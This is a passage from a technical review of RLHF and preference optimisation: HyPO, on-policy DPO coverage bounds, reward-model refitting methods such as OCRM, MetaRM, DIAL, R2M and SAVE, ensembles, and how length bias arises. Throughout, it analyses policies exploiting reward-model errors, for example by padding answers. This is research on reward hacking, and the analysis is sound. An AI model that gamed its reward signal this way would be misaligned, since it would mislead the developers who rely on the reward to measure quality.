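|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO improved the win rate and stayed closer to the reference policy at both sizes. It also drifted less than DPO when the larger model trained for five passes over the data instead of one.

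They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on general chat. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the average score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09. HyPO also penalized response length in these runs, so the KL penalty may not explain the whole difference. On the same hardware, training took three hours with DPO and 18 with HyPO.

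HyPO still had a lower win rate on summarisation than PPO had in published results. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that coverage may not explain all of online RLHF's advantage, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better than DPO's implicit one.

### How each round of on-policy DPO improves coverage

HyPO uses fresh samples to restrain the policy, but they add no information about what people prefer. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses on-policy DPO, which does collect new labels. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of responses, an annotator labels them, and DPO fits the next policy to the new pairs. The reference policy stays the same throughout.

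A policy that is closer to the best one writes more of the responses that matter for finding it. Labels on those responses give a more accurate estimate, which brings the next policy closer still. The theorem turns this into a recursion. Each policy in the analysis has a list of parameters, and r_k is a bound on the distance between the parameters of the policy in round k and those of the best policy. C(r) is the worst coverage of the best policy by any policy within distance r of it. With n pairs per round:

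(r_{k+1})² = A · C(r_k) / n

Here A stands for the remaining constants and a logarithmic factor. C(r) is 1 at distance zero and never exceeds e^(2r).

Suppose C(r) equals e^(2r), A/n is 0.01 and the initial distance is 3. If the bounds are exact, the distance after each of five rounds is 2.0, 0.75, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.11. Progress then nearly stops, because coverage is already close to perfect and only larger batches would reduce the remaining error. If all the pairs had come from the initial policy, the coverage term would have stayed at e^6, about 403. Five batches would then have reduced the distance only to 0.90, and reaching 0.11 would have taken about 315 batches.

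The method needs a minimum batch size to start making progress. In this illustration, if each batch were less than about 45% of its current size, the bound after the first round would be above 3, and there would be no guarantee of progress. In the theorem, the minimum is proportional to C(R), the coverage at the largest possible starting distance R. With batches above that minimum, the distance shrinks exponentially, by at least a constant factor per round, until it reaches a floor proportional to 1/√n.

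On the hardest problems, any method that learns only from the initial policy's responses needs on the order of C(R)/ε² pairs to get within a distance ε of the best policy. On-policy DPO needs on the order of R²/ε² or C(R) · log(R/ε), whichever is larger. With C(R) = 10,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, learning only from the initial policy's responses takes a million pairs and on-policy DPO takes about 46,000, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors. Both totals include a term proportional to C(R) because the first batch must come from the initial policy, whose coverage may be poor.

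The proof makes several assumptions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and the annotator draws labels from exactly those probabilities. If an AI judge supplies the labels, the policy converges to the judge's preferences instead.
- The logarithm of each policy's probability ratio to the initial policy is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a constant for each prompt, and some choice of weights gives the best policy exactly. This rules out the misspecification that Ackermann and colleagues describe.
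- The best policy's responses vary in every feature, so that comparisons between them can reveal every weight.
- Coverage worsens in a regular way with distance. The general bound e^(2r) always meets this condition, so the assumption is mild.

The totals above also assume that β is about 1/R, which keeps the true rewards bounded.

Based on the analysis, Kim and colleagues suggest collecting more labels in the first rounds, when coverage is poor, and in the last, when the aim is precision. They also suggest taking half of each batch from a fixed set of responses chosen to vary as widely as possible in their features. In theory, this second method removes the dependence on initial coverage and needs only two rounds, but choosing the set requires a separate calculation for every possible prompt.

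### From worst cases to real language models

A language model gives every possible response a non-zero probability, so no response is strictly uncovered, and with unlimited data the lemma of Xiong and colleagues would leave nothing undetermined. But in a real dataset, an unsampled response affects the loss no more than an impossible one, and any dataset can contain only a tiny fraction of the possible responses. Preference datasets also spread their samples over many prompts. Kim and colleagues, for example, generated only two responses per prompt in each round of their summarisation experiments.

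Experiments with verifiable rewards show that a very small probability of producing a correct response can have the same effect on training as zero probability. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes training with a reward for fully correct answers only. A model that had first learned the correct derivations reached about 85% exact matches, while the unmodified model stalled near 10% because it rarely produced a complete derivation that training could reward. The reward was accurate, so this failure has a different cause from a reward model's error.

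The largest ratio can also make coverage look much worse than it is. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a *coverage profile*, the share of the target policy's responses whose ratio is at least some number N. In the one-in-a-million case above, the coverage coefficient is about 21,600, but only 2.2% of the optimal policy's responses have a ratio over 1,000. In the first example, 90% of the target policy's responses have a ratio of 90, so poor coverage affects most of its responses even though the coefficient is much smaller.

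For tasks with right and wrong answers, Chen and colleagues prove that the coverage profile determines, up to constants, how far best-of-N falls short of the target policy. On a graph-reasoning task, the profile predicted success at large N better than KL divergence did. They studied pretrained models, not reward models, so their results do not establish what profile would make a reward model reliable. Developers could still estimate the profile during RLHF when the reference policy supplied the preference data, because for any response from the policy being trained, they can compute its probability under both that policy and the reference policy.

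The guarantees greatly overestimate how much data a real system needs. With a coefficient of 22,000, the bound for online RLHF guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 points only if the reward model's typical error on the data is under five millionths of a point. That would take roughly 50 billion comparisons, before accounting for constants and the reward model's complexity. If its constants are taken literally, the on-policy DPO theorem requires a batch of more than two billion pairs for a model with 1,000 features, even with perfect coverage.

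A policy can work in practice even when the data are extremely far from covering it in this sense. The larger HyPO policy was 49 nats from its reference, so a typical summary it wrote was about 10^21 times as probable under that policy as under the reference. Almost none of its summaries could have appeared in a dataset sampled from the reference, but GPT-4 preferred them in half of the comparisons.

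A reward model can generalise to responses that the preference data doesn't cover. Suppose it scores responses by a weighted sum of features, and B's features are exactly halfway between A's and C's. If the labels show that B is one point better than A, C must be one point better than B, even if nobody has compared C with anything. Song and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 100 responses, each with 16 features, and comparisons among only 50 of them. The best response was not among the 50, but both DPO and online reinforcement learning made it more probable. They then repeated the DPO test with 500 responses that had no features in common, and compared only half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, although it had no evidence that those responses were good.

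If a model generalises through features, the data need to cover those features, not every response. Kim and colleagues define coverage this way, by comparing how widely the features vary under the two policies, and note that the result can be far smaller than the largest probability ratio. In the one-feature example from the previous section, the feature x has the same spread under the SFT model and every trained policy. The feature-based coefficient is therefore 1, the best possible value, even for the policy centred on x = 3.1. That policy still does badly because the true reward is curved. If the true reward were a straight line, the SFT model's responses would be enough to learn its slope.

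## Adapting the reward model without new human labels

Once the policy has moved away from the SFT model, developers still have the original preference pairs. They can sample as many new responses as they like and compute the probability of any response under either model, but they do not know which of the new responses people would prefer.

Unlabelled responses alone cannot show which responses people prefer. If labellers have compared only A with B and the policy now mostly writes C, no number of unlabelled samples of C will show whether C is better than either. The new responses do show which of the old comparisons matter most now. Any further conclusion requires an assumption about how preferences carry over from old responses to new ones.

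### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues built a method on importance weighting, which they call *off-policy corrected reward modeling* (OCRM). It uses only the original labels. Each old pair gets a weight that is the product of two probability ratios:

w = [π(chosen | x) / π_SFT(chosen | x)] · [π(rejected | x) / π_SFT(rejected | x)]

Here π is the current policy. The label probability cancels because people judge a given pair the same way whichever model wrote it. Refitting the reward model then means minimising the usual loss with each pair's term multiplied by w.

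In the earlier three-response example, where the new policy mostly writes C, the ratios are about 0.1 for A and B and 90 for C. A comparison of A with B therefore gets a weight of 0.01, and a comparison of A with C gets 9. Of 1,000 pairs, the 20 or so that contain C carry about 97% of the weight. The refitted reward model concentrates on the right comparisons, but it learns from about 20 labels instead of 1,000.

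In the one-feature example, correct reweighting can keep the next round of training from lowering the true reward. After one round at β = 0.1, the policy's mean is 0.86, and the best-fitting line for its responses has a slope of 0.28, compared with 1.4 for the old line. If the next round starts from this policy and uses the reweighted line, the mean rises to 0.97 and the true reward to 0.96. With the old line, the mean would rise to 1.42 and the true reward would fall to 0.78.

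Reweighting again loses data. The policy is only 3.9 nats from the SFT model at that point, but by the usual measure of effective sample size, 130,000 weighted SFT responses are equivalent to about 50 fresh ones. For the policy centred on 3.1, reweighting fails. The highest x among the 130,000 responses would be about 1.2, and one or two responses near that value would carry nearly all the weight. The fitted slope would be about −0.3, whereas the best slope for that policy is −4.2.

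Ackermann and colleagues prove that the weighted fit approaches θ*, the best fit for the current policy, as the number of pairs grows. Their error bound is proportional to the largest possible weight, so if that weight is ten times larger, keeping the same error bound requires roughly 100 times as many pairs.

In principle the reward model should be refitted after every policy update, but that would take too much computation. OCRM instead trains the policy on 100,000 samples, refits the reward model once, and repeats. At each refit, it replaces the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy, because the new reward model should be accurate on that policy's outputs. It also resets the value network and optimiser.

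The team tested the method with a gold reward model of 8 billion parameters, which labelled 278,496 pairs of summaries and later judged the policies' summaries against human-written references. With Pythia 1B, a small open language model, PPO won 62.9% of these comparisons and three-stage OCRM won 73.6%, averaged over three seeds, with 300,000 training samples each. OCRM also beat PPO in single runs with larger models and in a run where GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and the final judgements (70.4% against 57.0%). The extra fitting added about 19% to the training time.

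### How much of the gain comes from the weights

Raw weights on whole responses vary too widely to use, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of e^100 into about 1.1 and a ratio of e^−100 into about 0.9. They also mixed 10% of the new distribution into the denominator, which caps the ratio at 10 before they apply the power. By their published formula, no pair in the main experiments could have a weight above 1.0023, and even a ratio of e^−100 would reduce a pair's weight by only about a tenth.

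They defend the exponent as roughly a geometric mean of the ratios for individual tokens. Their chatbot responses have 106 tokens each, so a geometric mean over both responses in a pair would need an exponent of about 0.005, which is about five times the exponent they used.

Stronger weighting did not clearly help either. In single runs of two-stage OCRM without the mixing, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, all above PPO's 64.4%. These runs cover a wide range of weights, since an exponent of 0.03 turns a ratio of e^100 into about 20.

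A separate single-seed ablation shows where much of the improvement came from:

| Training run | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with value network and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the moved reference policy | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference policy while keeping the original reward model gives 7.9 of the 12.1 points, possibly because it weakens the KL penalty. In the idealised case where each round solves the KL-penalised objective exactly, a round multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β), so three rounds with an unchanged reward model give the same policy as one round with β divided by three. Ackermann and colleagues anticipated the objection that a weaker penalty could explain the gain, and tuned β for ordinary PPO. This raised the gold score, but not to the level of the full method.

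That leaves about 4 points for refitting, weighting and the resets together, and results vary by 2 or 3 points between seeds. The experiment also lacks a control in which the reward model is refitted with equal weights. Even without correction, a second fit may produce a model with slightly different errors, which the policy has not yet learned to exploit.

Refitting less often worked better, even though the argument for the method implies that more frequent refits should track the policy better. The team plausibly suggests that this is because the value network is inaccurate just after each reset.

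The clearest evidence that the weights themselves help comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with four hidden units. With the raw weights, three rounds of reweighting came close to the best policy, while ordinary PPO improved and then got worse. The language-model experiments show that the whole procedure helps, but because their weights were so close to 1, these experiments barely test the correction that motivated the procedure.

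### MetaRM and DIAL train on unlabelled responses

Reweighting uses the new policy only through its probabilities. Two other methods feed its unlabelled responses into the reward model's training.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, started from the observation that reward models give increasingly similar scores to different responses as PPO training goes on. They took this as a loss of the ability to tell responses apart. MetaRM takes the old preference pairs and several fresh responses to each prompt, and measures how far apart the scores of the fresh responses are:

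J = (2/k²) · sum over pairs of sigmoid(|r(x, s_i) − r(x, s_j)|)

Here k is the number of responses to the prompt. Each training step has two parts. The first moves the reward model's parameters a short way in the direction that increases J. The second computes the gradient of the ordinary preference loss at that temporary position and applies it to the original parameters:

θ′ = θ + η∇J(θ), then θ_new = θ − α∇L(θ′)

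To a first approximation, this gives more influence to old pairs that also train the reward model to score the new responses further apart. It assumes that these score differences reflect quality. J depends on the absolute difference between scores, so it is just as high when the reward model ranks the new responses backwards. The scores may also have converged legitimately, because the policy's responses had become more alike.

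The team alternated MetaRM and PPO for several rounds with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Human raters compared the trained policy's answers with the SFT model's on 100 prompts per task. On helpfulness prompts, the policy won 44%, 65%, 69% and 65% of comparisons in rounds one to four. On summaries, it won 54%, 57%, 63%, 77% and 69% in rounds one to five. With 100 prompts, a drop of a few points could be due to chance, but the last round was worse than the one before on all three tasks, according to both the human raters and GPT-4.

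The reward was still rising in the fourth round on dialogue. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on GPT-4 or human evaluation to decide when to stop, so their method still needs outside judgements to avoid overoptimisation. Its best round outperformed ordinary PPO, but they compared several rounds of training with one PPO baseline, and the extra rounds may explain part of the difference.

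*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) addresses a related problem, in which labels exist for one kind of text, the source, but not for another, the target. Its method, DIAL, adds two heads to a language model. The reward head learns from the source labels. The critic head learns to tell source text from target text by estimating the Wasserstein distance between their embeddings, the internal vectors that represent each text. This distance is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Training adjusts the critic to increase the estimate and the language model to reduce it. If this succeeds, the reward head can no longer use anything that distinguishes the two kinds of text.

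With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, DIAL raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% when the labels were in English and the test pairs in Korean, Thai or Chinese. This matched a model trained on labels in the target languages, which averaged 65.9%. Transfer from short arguments to full student essays went less well. DIAL's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.577, compared with 0.516 for a model trained only on the short arguments and 0.857 for one trained on labelled essays.

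Translation suits the method's assumption because it changes the words but mostly preserves what makes an answer good. A policy that is exploiting a reward model may violate that assumption. Matching two sets of embeddings does not determine which response should match which, so training could make the distance small by placing the policy's bad responses where the SFT model's good ones are, and the reward model would then rank them wrongly. Wu and Choudhury measured accuracy on fixed target datasets in these tests, so the results do not show how DIAL would perform with a policy that keeps changing in response to its scores.

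### R2M and SAVE use the reward model's own scores as labels

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, present R2M, a method that gives the reward model the hidden states that the policy's last layer produces for a response. An attention module combines these states with the reward model's own representation of the same text, and the combined representation gets more weight as training goes on.

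After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and treats them as a preference pair. It updates the attention module and the final scoring layer with the Bradley–Terry loss on these pairs, plus a smaller term that encourages one response to stand out from the rest. The large language model inside the reward model stays frozen, which keeps computation low.

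R2M raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on Reddit summaries from 75.3% with plain RLOO to 81.6%. RLOO is a relative of GRPO that compares each response's score with the average of the others. On AlpacaEval, R2M raised the length-controlled win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 28.4% to 34.5%. The model's answers were also shorter than with plain RLOO, so longer answers do not explain the gain.

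SAVE, the method that Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, propose, adds a second output to the reward model, the value head, which predicts the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy generates a group of responses to each prompt, and SAVE subtracts the predicted average from each response's score.
2. It discards responses whose difference is close to zero. The threshold is strict at first and loosens during training.
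3. It raises the scores of the remaining responses that were above the average and lowers those that were below. Prompts with responses on only one side are left out of this update.
4. The value head learns the new average, and the policy trains on the updated scores.

The original 3-billion-parameter reward model had an average accuracy of 76.0% on six benchmarks. SAVE raised this to 77.3% using responses from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, whereas further training on ordinary labelled pairs raised it only to 76.4%. A policy trained against the improved reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 54.2% on AlpacaEval, compared with 51.7% for one trained against the original.

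These gains are small, and not all of them come from correcting distribution shift. When Wang and colleagues froze the policy so that its responses never drifted, accuracy still reached 76.5%. The benchmarks also use fixed sets of responses rather than responses from the policy being trained. The team acknowledges that it relied on automatic benchmarks and AI judges, and that human studies would give stronger evidence.

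### When self-generated labels repeat the reward model's errors

If a reward model ranks two responses wrongly and is then trained on its own ranking, the training raises the worse response's score further above the better one's. The error can shrink only if what the model learns from other pairs outweighs this effect.

Self-training can average out a reward model's random labeling errors, but it reproduces a consistent bias. Suppose people care only about quality, while the reward model's score is quality plus half of length, with both features independent and normally distributed on the same scale. This model ranks about 85% of pairs correctly. If a second model with the same two features learns from an unlimited number of new pairs labeled by the first, it will also give length half the weight of quality and be right about 85% of the time. If 15% of the labels had instead been wrong at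 random, the second model would have learned to score quality alone.

Both teams ran a version of this experiment. Huang and colleagues updated only the scoring layer, using labels from the reward model's original scores and no information from the policy. On summaries, the win rate fell to 66.9%, compared with 75.3% for RLOO with a fixed reward model. On AlpacaEval, the same procedure raised Llama 3's win rate slightly, from 28.4% to 31.0%. When Wang and colleagues trained on plain pairs of highest- and lowest-scoring responses, average accuracy stayed at 76.0% or 76.1%.

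Ackermann and colleagues tested a rival method that bases its labels on agreement among the policy's responses. It samples ten answers to a prompt, groups those with the same meaning, and labels an answer from the largest group as better than one from outside it. In their implementation, this method did worse than PPO in three of four settings. Common answers are not necessarily good, particularly after training has pushed the policy towards answers the reward model overrates.

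Huang and colleagues reply that the hidden states add information that the original scores lack. Their controls support this. Replacing the hidden states with random noise cut the AlpacaEval win rate from 34.5% to 25.4%. On held-out preference pairs, R2M's accuracy was between 77% and 79%, compared with 72.3% for the original reward model. But those pairs were fixed, so the accuracy test does not cover the policy's latest responses. The hidden states also come from a policy that is learning to satisfy this reward model. The paper's theorem gives R2M a tighter error bound only if the combined representation already points towards the ideal one, and a tighter bound does not guarantee a smaller error.

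They also argue that the term that makes one response stand out does not amplify noise, because random errors cancel on average. This holds for independent errors with a mean of zero, but if a reward model consistently overrates one style, its errors do not cancel. The term also standardises the scores within each group, so scores of 1.001, 1.002 and 1.003 have the same effect as scores of 1, 2 and 3.

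Wang and colleagues rely on SAVE's filter. They point out that the highest- and lowest-scoring responses may be equally good, in which case a plain pair forces the reward model to learn a difference that does not exist. The filter addresses this problem by removing pairs with close scores, and the comparison with plain pairs suggests that SAVE's design helps. The filter does not remove confident mistakes, which have large score gaps and are the first to pass. In the length example, keeping only the pairs with large score gaps would leave the weight on length unchanged.

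The theoretical argument for SAVE describes training as a contest in which the policy finds responses that expose the reward model's errors, and updates to the reward model then reduce those errors. The proof assumes that the reward model's loss depends on these errors. But SAVE computes the loss entirely from the reward model's own scores and predicted averages, so the loss can be as low for a confidently wrong ranking as for a confidently right one.

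OCRM avoids this problem because it uses only comparisons that the original annotators labeled, although it can run out of relevant ones.

### KL penalties and ensembles

Developers can also leave the reward model as it is and limit how much the policy relies on doubtful scores. The simplest way is a stronger KL penalty, but the penalty can be too strong. In the one-feature example, raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 would cut the average true reward from 0.94 to 0.70, because the policy would stop well short of the peak. Developers would not be able to detect this mistake from the reward model's scores.

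The penalty also depends only on probabilities, so it treats a move towards better answers the same as an equally large move towards answers that exploit an error. Gao and colleagues found that it did no more than early stopping in their PPO runs. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, PPO's gold score was higher at β = 0.03 than at the default of 0.05, so a penalty stronger than the default would probably have lowered the score.

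An *ensemble* is a set of reward models trained on the same preferences. The policy trains on their lowest score, or on their average minus a penalty for disagreement. This should reduce the reward for unfamiliar responses, because the models are likely to disagree about them. Ackermann and colleagues cite three studies in which ensembles improved the trained policy, and note that ensembles could be combined with their method.

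Ensembles work when their members make different errors. Suppose five reward models each learn from a different 1,000 SFT responses in the one-feature example, with the same measurement noise as before. If they are quadratic curves, their scores at x = 3.1 typically miss the true value by about 4.4 in either direction, so taking the lowest score gives a strong warning. If they are straight lines, they all have the same wrong shape, so their scores typically differ from their average of 4.4 by only about 0.4. The lowest of the five would be about 3.9, while the true reward is −3.4.

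In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) found the same weakness in language models. Ensembles reduced the policy's exploitation of reward-model errors but did not eliminate it. They worked better when their members started from different pretraining runs, rather than differing only in fine-tuning, but even these members shared some errors that the policy could still exploit.

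## How length bias arises and grows during training

The errors shared by all members of an ensemble often include a preference for long answers. This preference has a sound basis, because longer answers tend to contain more. In the South African example, GPT-4 could not have expressed caution about its answer in two words. A reward model that gave no credit for such content would misjudge many pairs, so a preference for length is a bias only when it favors padding.

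### Completeness and padding in the labels

In most preference pairs, the longer answer has both more words and more content. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) separated length from content with specially built pairs. The judges were five language models of the kind developers use to compare finished models and to label preference pairs.

Each of the 25 truncation pairs contained a complete answer, averaging 485 words, and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. Each of the 50 expansion pairs contained an original answer and a longer version that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written without adding facts. The originals averaged 64 words and the rewrites 178. A judge that responds only to content should choose a complete answer over a truncated one and call an original and its expansion a tie. The last column below is the share of expansion pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer,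 minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

| Judge | Chose the complete answer | Net preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 96% | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | −0.12 |

All five judges favoured more complete answers, and Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro also clearly favoured longer answers that added no facts. With only 50 pairs, the margin of error on the last column is up to about 0.28, so the other three results could be chance. The pairs are also imperfect, because in 16 of them the "expansion" was shorter than the original, which made the longer answer the one without padding.

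Soumik also had the judges fill in a scoring rubric, reason step by step and judge each pair in both orders. This moved GPT-4o's net preference from −0.04 to +0.28 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.14. The same procedure raised Claude's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%. A developer who tunes a judge to agree with people could therefore also be adding length bias.

Existing preference datasets also lean towards longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) counted how often the longer response was preferred in three of them. The rate was 55.7% in WebGPT, where people compared long answers to general questions, and 59.6% in Stack, where upvotes on technical answers served as labels. It was 63.1% in RLCD, where a language model was instructed to be helpful when writing the "preferred" responses and unhelpful when writing the others, and nobody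 compared them.

These rates reflect both deserved preference and bias. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) lists annotators' preference for longer text as one likely cause of length bias in reward models, but does not measure that preference.

### Why reward models learn length so readily

A reward model whose only feature was which response is longer would score the longer one 0.23 points higher given the rate at which longer responses are preferred in WebGPT, and 0.54 points higher given the rate in RLCD. These gaps are small, yet the scores of real reward models correlated strongly with length. Singhal and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 7B, scored eight responses to each prompt, and computed the correlation between score and length within each set of eight. The correlation averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

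WebGPT's labels favoured length least, but its reward model's scores correlated most with length, probably because the model had learned little else. It predicted only 61.5% of held-out labels correctly, about six points better than always choosing the longer answer. The correlation depends on how much of the variation in scores comes from length rather than from other features. If length contributes a standard deviation of 0.3 points to scores and all other features together also contribute 0.3, the correlation is 0.71. If the other features contribute 1 point, the correlation is 0.29, although the weight on length is the same.

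Length is also easy to learn because it can be measured the same way on every topic, while judging accuracy takes different knowledge for each question. To see which pairs the reward model was learning from, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the two responses' scores on every training pair over several passes through the data. On most pairs the gap stayed near zero. When the model was confident, it usually favoured the longer response, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where people had preferred the shorter one. The team concluded that the model may rely too heavily on a small set of easy pairs in which length predicts the preference. This is plausible, but any model that relied on length would show the same pattern, whatever the cause.

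Their test with balanced data is better evidence about the cause. They removed pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at every difference in length, then trained new reward models. The correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack, so the imbalance in the labels caused the correlation in those datasets. Accuracy on WebGPT also fell, to 52.6%, which supports the view that the original model had learned little apart from length. On RLCD the correlation barely changed, from 0.67 to 0.62. A reward model can learn a feature that accompanies length, such as the number of suggestions in an answer, and that feature can still correlate with length after the word counts are balanced.

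Shen and colleagues found weaker correlations, between 0.18 and 0.39 for three reward models, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. These figures are not comparable with correlations among responses to a single prompt, because the researchers pooled responses to different prompts. Scores for different prompts have no common zero point, and some prompts need longer answers than others.

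### How optimisation amplifies a small preference

Suppose the SFT model's responses have a mean length of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 60, and the reward model adds 0.005 points per token. Other things being equal, a response that is 100 tokens longer than another scores 0.5 points higher. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will mildly prefer the longer response, choosing it 62% of the time.

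Training against this score at β = 0.1 makes the length bias much stronger. If the two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, the optimal policy writes the longer one e^(0.5/0.1) ≈ 148 times as often. In effect, training raises the reward model's odds in favor of the longer response to the power 1/β, which is 10 here.

If lengths are normally distributed, the mean rises by the slope times the variance divided by β, as in the one-feature example:

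0.005 × 3,600 / 0.1 = 180 tokens

The average response is now 380 tokens long, three standard deviations above the old mean. Other values of β give these results:

| β | Mean length (tokens) | KL from the SFT model (nats) | Share of SFT responses at least this long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 236 | 0.2 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 290 | 1.1 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 380 | 4.5 | 1 in 740 |
| 0.05 | 560 | 18 | 1 in a billion |

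At β = 0.1, half of the policy's responses are longer than 380 tokens. A dataset of 65,000 pairs sampled from the SFT model would contain about 175 responses that long, nearly all paired with much shorter ones. If the two lengths in a pair are independent, there is about a 12% chance that the dataset includes any comparison between two such responses. The reward model must now rank long responses against each other, though its training data contains almost no such comparisons.

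Even a bias that concerns only length shifts the distribution of other features. To fill 380 tokens where 200 used to be enough, the policy has to add material such as further examples, caveats or a closing summary. The reward model then has to score these in amounts and combinations that were rare in its training data.

The shift can also create the bias, for the same reason that the straight line failed in the one-feature example. Suppose that, other things being equal, the true value of a response of L tokens is

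0.005(L − 200) − 0.000025(L − 200)²

which rises until 300 tokens and then falls. The best straight line for the SFT model's responses has a slope of exactly 0.005, so the reward model gives length the right average credit at the lengths it learned from. After optimisation at β = 0.1, the average score has risen by 0.9 points and the average true value by only 0.09. In this case nobody who labelled the data had a taste for padding.

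A real score depends on many things besides length. If score and length are jointly normally distributed across the reference policy's responses, the optimal policy's mean length rises by

correlation × standard deviation of score × standard deviation of length / β

How much longer responses become during training depends on the correlation between length and reward, how widely the reward scores vary, and how strong the KL penalty is.

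### What the first PPO experiments found

Singhal and colleagues ran PPO with each of their three reward models, and responses became longer every time. They then sorted responses from before and after training into 20-token length bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. Any remaining gain came from responses moving into longer bands.

They also trained policies on a reward that depended only on length. It was highest at a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT, and fell in proportion to the distance from that target. As a simpler baseline, they sampled eight responses from the SFT model and kept the longest. The last three columns give each method's win rate against ordinary SFT responses, as judged by a panel of simulated annotators built on OpenAI models.

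| Dataset | Length before and after PPO (tokens) | Share of reward gain within length bands | PPO, learned reward | PPO, length-only reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% | 52% |

On WebGPT, longer responses explained all but 2% of the gain in reward. The 2% figure is uncertain because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, where the lengths overlapped more, 15% of the gain was not explained by length. This method also attributes to length the effect of any useful content that longer responses added. The gain on Stack depended least on length, possibly because its SFT responses were already close to the maximum length.

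The length-only reward matched the learned reward models to within two points on all three datasets, about the size of the sampling error with 500 test prompts. The simulated annotators may have had a length bias, which would inflate the results of both kinds of training. That bias cannot be the whole explanation, because on WebGPT, responses from the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight SFT samples averaged 141 tokens and won 48%.

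Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains why the length-only reward improved the win rate. Repetitive filler is improbable under the SFT model, so the penalty pushes the policy to lengthen responses with fuller descriptions instead. When they removed the penalty, the WebGPT responses grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%. Some added length was therefore useful, but training with the learned reward model lengthened responses to 230 tokens for about the same win rate that the length-only reward reached at 118.

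In practice, training does not closely follow the formula for the optimal policy. Under the formula, tripling the KL coefficient should cut the growth in length to a third. On WebGPT the growth fell further, from 130 tokens to 20. On Stack it fell only from 54 to 47, and on RLCD it rose slightly, from 35 to 38. PPO runs stop before they reach the optimal policy, and limits on response length also constrain some of them.

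Shen and colleagues found that responses kept getting longer throughout PPO training on Anthropic's data. The total increase was 34% for Alpaca (a chat-tuned version of LLaMA), 7% for LLaMA and 2% for BLOOMZ (another open model). The pooled correlations between reward and length would suggest the opposite order, since the correlation was weakest for Alpaca's reward model and strongest for BLOOMZ's.

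They also trained two policies to summarise Reddit posts, one with β = 0.05 and one with no KL penalty. The unpenalised policy's summaries were more than four times as long, and their win rate, as judged by GPT-4, was 42%, compared with 58% for the penalised policy's. In the worked example, there is no best policy at β = 0, because a longer response always scores higher. Removing the penalty also lets the policy exploit every other error in the reward model, so length may not be the only reason for the lower win rate.

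### How DPO acquires the same bias

DPO fits the same labels with the same Bradley–Terry loss. If the labels in the worked example follow a preference of 0.005 points per token, the policy that fits them exactly again has a mean length of 380 tokens.

The implicit reward also gives training an easy way to favour longer responses without learning what makes an answer better. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a small change to every token adds up to more in a longer response. At β = 0.1, giving a 300-token answer an implicit reward 0.5 higher than that of a 200-token answer requires an extra 5 nats of log-probability relative to the reference policy. Making every token in both answers about 5% more probable is enough, because the longer answer has 100 more tokens. Training can move in this direction by making the policy less likely to stop, which leaves slightly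 more probability for every other token.

Standard DPO also trains on fixed pairs, whose lengths stay the same while the policy's responses grow. The loss may therefore not reflect that typical responses are now longer than almost anything in the dataset. Singhal and colleagues also found, as other researchers had, that DPO lengthened outputs.

### Length bias in recent reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years, and many now select their training data to counter it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. One was an older model based on DeBERTa, a small text encoder. The other four were at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, which ranks reward models by how often they pick the better response.

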